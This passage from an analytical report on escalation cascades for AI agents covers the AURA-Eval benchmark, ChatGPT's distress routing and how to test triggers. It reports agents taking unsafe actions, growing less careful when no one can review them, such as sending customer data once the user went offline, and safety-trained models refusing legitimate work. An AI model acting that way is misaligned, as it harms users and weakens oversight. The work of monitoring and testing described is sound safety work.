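A cascade would hardly need a separate trigger for dangerous actions if agents were reliably careful with them. In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) tested how careful agents are, using 157 recorded runs in which a risk arose from ordinary work rather than from an attacker. They cut each run where the risk appeared or just before the agent acted on it, and had 20 models each write the next thought and action. Three language models then voted on whether each action was safe.

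Shang and colleagues also edited the recordings, changing one source of risk at a time and keeping the task as similar as possible:

- how harmful the action's direct output is, such as a scheduling error or a leaked password
- how many people or things the action touches
- how vulnerable they are
- how much else depends on the thing affected
- whether anyone can review the action before it takes effect
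- whether anyone can restore the earlier state afterwards

In one edit, the request to shut a computer down at midnight stays the same, but the computer runs an intensive-care monitor instead of video-editing software. With the edits, the benchmark has 1,249 items.

A model could score well on such items by refusing everything. To prevent this, Shang and colleagues built versions of the same situation in which the agent can do what the user asked without causing the harm, and versions in which it can't. The table gives the share of unsafe actions in each kind.

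| Models | A safe way to do the task exists | No safe way exists |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | 5.4% to 7.4% | 26.8% to 40.0% |
| Other open-weight models | 12.0% to 21.5% | 57.9% to 82.6% |

When there was no safe way to carry out the request, frontier models most often proposed an alternative, while open-weight models more often went ahead. Open-weight models with extra safety training refused more often than the other open-weight models, even when a safe way existed. In a cascade, such refusals would leave legitimate deletions undone.

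The gap between the rows matters most for a cascade because it estimates how much the strong tier improves decisions about risky actions. Where no safe way exists, even the worst frontier model acted unsafely 18 percentage points less often than the best open-weight model. In the escalation inequality, an 18-point reduction on a step with $10,000 at stake is worth $1,800. These situations are much harder than an average deletion, so the gap on ordinary work is surely smaller. A frontier model that still acts unsafely in more than a quarter of these hard cases can't be the last safeguard.

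Shang and colleagues found the largest effect when they removed the chance for someone to check an action first, which made 45 of 86 safely handled cases unsafe. Increasing the number of people or things affected turned 14 of 78 safe cases unsafe. In one case, models at first held back from sending customer data to an outside party, then sent it once the user had approved the sharing in advance and gone offline. Errors do more harm when nobody is there to intercept them, but these models became less careful. Agents that run overnight routinely work with nobody there to intercept their errors.

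Even when Llama 3.1 8B wrote out the danger and its likely consequences, about half of its actions were also unsafe. An outside trigger could catch some of these cases by reading the small model's thoughts and escalating whenever they mention a danger. It would miss many other unsafe actions, because they most often followed thoughts that didn't recognise the risk at all.

The safety votes, cast by a panel of five language models, matched human labels on 66 of the 84 actions that Shang and colleagues checked, or 79%. That agreement is high enough to support conclusions about gaps of 20 points or more between groups of models, but not about differences of a few points. Each item also tests only one decision, and every recording contains a risk, so the benchmark can't be used to measure how often a trigger would interrupt harmless steps.

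### A trigger for sensitive conversations in ChatGPT

OpenAI has used a consequence-based trigger in ChatGPT, which already had a router that chose between a fast chat model and a slower reasoning model. In September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that conversations with signs of acute distress would soon go to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. OpenAI's reason was that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently. A distressed message can be short and easy to answer fluently, so a router that checks only for difficulty could miss it.

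Later that month, Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, said the company had begun testing the system (quoted in Willison, 2025). It decided message by message whether to switch models, and it switched only temporarily, either to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for such conversations.

In October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent and 0.01% contained possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also reported that undesired responses had fallen by 65% to 80% across several mental-health areas. But OpenAI had retrained the default model and added other safeguards in the same period, so these figures don't show how much the rerouting contributed. OpenAI says useful recall requires tolerating some false positives, but it gives no recall or false-alarm rate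 for its detector.

On 11 December 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching to the reasoning model for users of the free and Go plans, according to its *ChatGPT Release Notes*. OpenAI described this as a way to maximise choice. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reports that the change also removed the routing of distressed users, and that Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router. It suggests cost was another likely motive, since the router had raised the use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers.

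A later help page, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, again describes automatic switching for the default model, but only for "more complex tasks", and says users can turn it off. It doesn't mention sensitive conversations, so it's unclear whether distress still triggers a switch.

There is a reasonable case for the removal, because escalation prevents less harm as the fast model improves and $p - q$ shrinks. By October, the updated default model complied with OpenAI's guidelines in 91% of difficult test conversations about self-harm, up from 77%. Still, if The Decoder is right, users lost a safety measure because it shared a mechanism with a feature that saved or cost money for reasons unrelated to safety. A separate trigger would have been cheap to keep, since signs of suicidal thoughts appear in only about one message in 2,000. Even with ten false alarms for every real case, it would have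 sent about 0.55% of messages to the stronger model. A company that builds a cascade for agents has the same reason to keep its trigger for irreversible commands separate from its router for difficult ones.

A warning sign judged on its own also "may appear benign" without context from earlier conversations, so OpenAI has since added short notes about safety-relevant statements from those conversations. Similarly, a trigger that sees only the deletion command at step 31 may judge it harmless because it lacks the context of earlier steps.

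### Building a test

This evidence doesn't show whether a company's own cascade will catch its agent's consequential steps, but the company can find out by building a test from the agent's transcripts.

The test starts with people labeling which steps are consequential. They should see the exact command and the state of the system it would act on, but not the fast model's confidence, the trigger's score or the outcome of the run. Otherwise they may label the steps that went wrong instead, which is the problem with the existing training labels. Shang and colleagues' six sources of risk make a good checklist, and it helps to estimate the loss in dollars where possible. A separate label should record whether the action was correct.

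Two people should label each step, because they will sometimes disagree. In *AURA-Eval*, human labellers agreed on whether an action was safe about 89% of the time. Someone should settle the disputed cases rather than drop them, since a test with only clear cases is easier than the real work.

The test then needs steps from all four combinations of difficulty and stakes.

| | Little to lose | A great deal to lose |
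|---|---|---|
| Easy for the cheap tier | Listing the tables | Deleting 2,000 records with no version history |
| Hard for the cheap tier | Interpreting the import log | Writing a script that merges payment histories for good |

The most important steps to test are easy ones where a mistake could do serious harm, such as a one-word approval that triggers a payment, an email sent to every customer instead of one, or a one-line change to access rights. The tester should report recall for these steps separately, because good results on the hard steps could hide misses on them.

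The most direct way to test whether a signal tracks stakes is to compare pairs of nearly identical steps. The tester takes one deletion and changes a single fact, such as whether the table keeps old versions. The command is equally easy to write in both cases, but one mistake costs $5 and the other $10,000. If its score stays the same, the trigger isn't responding to the stakes. Shang and colleagues made edits like this to test agents rather than triggers. People can also word inputs to mislead a router, so the test should include steps where text from outsiders makes a dangerous action look harmless.

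#### Comparing triggers at the same escalation rate

Any trigger can reach 100% recall by escalating every step. When Lin and colleagues removed the first stage of its training, DreamGuard intervened in every unsafe run on ASSE-Security but also interrupted 92% of the safe ones. Recall is informative only alongside the escalation rate, so the tester should choose a rate, such as 5% of ordinary steps, and adjust each trigger's threshold to match it.

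Random escalation is the minimum standard. A cascade that escalates 5% of steps at random catches 5% of the consequential ones on average. A trigger that does no better at the same escalation rate is useless for this purpose, however well it predicts failure.

A plain list of dangerous tools and commands is a harder baseline to beat. A list has no threshold to adjust, so the tester should measure how often it fires and set the other triggers to fire at the same rate. If the list fires on 2% of steps and catches 80% of the consequential ones, a learned trigger that also fires on 2% has to catch more than 80% to be worth training.

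#### Checking that the strong tier decides better

Catching a wrong step doesn't help if the strong tier then approves it. To test for this, the tester can give each flagged step to the strong tier with the same context the cascade would pass, run its decision on a copy of the database, and measure the share of wrong actions it stops and the share of correct actions it blocks. If the trigger catches 90% of wrong consequential actions and the strong tier stops 80% of those, the cascade prevents 72% of all wrong consequential actions.

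Ordinary transcripts contain too few mistakes to test whether the stronger model catches them. If the fast model gets 1% of deletions wrong, 45 flagged deletions will probably contain no wrong ones. The tester therefore has to plant errors, such as a truncated query several steps earlier, an outdated list of accounts or a filter that matches too many rows. Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones, so the result is only a rough guide. But if the stronger model approves most of the planted errors, the handoff needs work before the trigger does.

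### Why accuracy misleads when consequential steps are rare

Suppose a trigger has 90% recall and raises a false alarm on 5% of routine steps. The table shows its results over 10,000 steps, of which 50 (0.5%) are consequential. That share is somewhat below the 0.8% of tool calls that looked irreversible in Anthropic's sample.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequential steps | 45 | 5 | 50 |
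| Routine steps | 498 | 9,452 | 9,950 |
| All steps | 543 | 9,457 | 10,000 |

The trigger classifies 9,497 of the 10,000 steps correctly, an accuracy of about 95%. A trigger that never flags anything would be correct on 9,950, or 99.5%, but would miss all 50 dangerous steps. Random escalation at the same rate would catch two or three of the 50, and this trigger catches about 17 times as many.

Only one flagged step in 12 is consequential. Whether that is acceptable depends on where the flagged steps go. Sending all 543 to the strong tier costs about $27 at 5 cents each, or about $272 at 50 cents each for long transcripts. If every consequential step resembles the deletion in the earlier example, where escalation saves $60 on average, the 45 catches save $2,700, which easily justifies paying for the false alarms.

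Human reviewers, however, would cost more than they save. At $10 per question, 543 questions cost $5,430. Even a person who never made a mistake would save only $100 per deletion on average, or $4,500 in all, because the cheap tier is wrong 1% of the time. The company would do better to have the strong tier review the flagged steps and send people only the ones it can't settle.

The problem is worse for rarer events. If OpenAI ran a detector with the same error rates on a million messages, 500 of which showed signs of suicidal thoughts, it would catch 450 of those and wrongly flag almost 50,000 others. OpenAI compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. A usable detector for such rare cases needs a false-alarm rate far below 5%.

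A false-alarm rate per step also adds up over a run. If the alarms are independent, the chance that a harmless 40-step run has at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^{40} \approx 87\%$$

To interrupt only 5% of harmless runs, the trigger could raise a false alarm on at most about 0.13% of steps. This is why Lin and colleagues calibrate on the highest score in each run. Anyone comparing two triggers should check whether their false-alarm rates are per step or per run, because a trigger with a 5% rate per step would interrupt far more than 5% of harmless runs.

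### How many labelled cases the test needs

A trigger that catches all 20 deletions in a test might still miss one in ten in use. If its true miss rate is $m$, the chance that it catches every one of $n$ independent cases is $(1-m)^n$. The largest miss rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-m)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

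If the trigger misses none of 20 consequential cases, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 14%. If it misses none of 300, the rate is probably below 1%. A company that wants to claim 99% recall therefore needs to test at least 300 consequential cases, and the trigger must catch all of them.

The range is wider when the trigger misses some steps. If it catches 45 of 50 consequential steps, its true recall could be from about 79% to 96%. DreamGuard appears to have caught 26 of 27 runs on SafetyDrift, which is compatible with missing 16% of such runs.

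If consequential steps make up 0.5% of the total, a tester has to label about 60,000 steps to find 300. Few companies will do that by hand, so most will have to construct cases by editing real transcripts. Constructed cases work for measuring recall, but they are a poor guide to how often the trigger fires in normal use, so the tester should measure the false-alarm rate on a random sample of real steps. The tester should then combine recall and the false-alarm rate with the real share of consequential steps, as in the table above.

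OpenAI similarly tests its models on conversations chosen because they are likely to go wrong, and warns that the error rates from those tests don't represent normal use.

Constructed cases also have to differ from each other. Three hundred versions of one deletion with different table names are closer to one case than to 300. Shang and colleagues account for this kind of similarity by resampling recordings rather than items when they calculate uncertainty, because their 1,249 items come from only 157 recordings.

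Even 300 varied cases support the claim only for actions like the ones in the test. If the company later gives the agent a tool for issuing refunds, a perfect record on deletions is no evidence that the cascade will catch refunds, so the tester has to add cases for the new tool.

### Lists of dangerous tools and learned judges

The simplest way to trigger escalation is with a list. The company writes down the tools and commands that can do lasting damage, and ordinary code escalates any step that uses one. This check treats the same command the same way every time and takes almost no compute, and anyone can read the list to see what it covers. If the list misses something, an engineer can find out why and add a line.

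But harm often depends on what a command acts on. A list that contains only `clear bgp` treats resetting one connection the same as resetting all of them. A more detailed rule can check for the asterisk that resets them all, just as Lehrburger's payout threshold checks the amount, but the asterisk doesn't show whether the operator wanted that. Command patterns also can't show that a computer is monitoring a patient, that a shared folder holds a confidential file, or that the person who normally approves payments has gone home.

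A learned judge can take such facts into account if they are in its input, but nobody can predict where it will fail. PolicyGuard caught 85% of unsafe runs on ASSE-Security but 22% on SafetyDrift, while TRACES caught 96% on SafetyDrift but 16% on Agent Security Bench. A company that tested either judge only on the benchmark where it did best would have greatly overestimated its protection elsewhere. A judge's mistakes are also harder to fix, because retraining it to catch one kind of deletion may change how it treats others.

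The company can combine the list and the judge by letting the judge add escalations but never cancel one the list requires. If the list catches 35 of the 50 consequential steps and the judge catches 12 of the remaining 15, together they catch 47. Their false alarms also add up, so the judge should run at a lower escalation rate than it would alone. The tester should score the judge only on the steps the list misses, since catching the same obvious deletions twice adds nothing.

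A list of safe commands works better than a list of dangerous ones because the company only pays for an unnecessary call to the strong tier if someone leaves a harmless command off the safe list, whereas a dangerous command left off the dangerous list runs unchecked. In the database run, the safe list could consist of commands that only read tables, logs and settings. The cascade would then escalate the five small edits and the deletion without estimating the risk of any step. The judge could later learn from the strong tier's decisions which kinds of edit are safe enough to leave to the cheap tier, but deletions from tables without a version history would stay off the safe list permanently.
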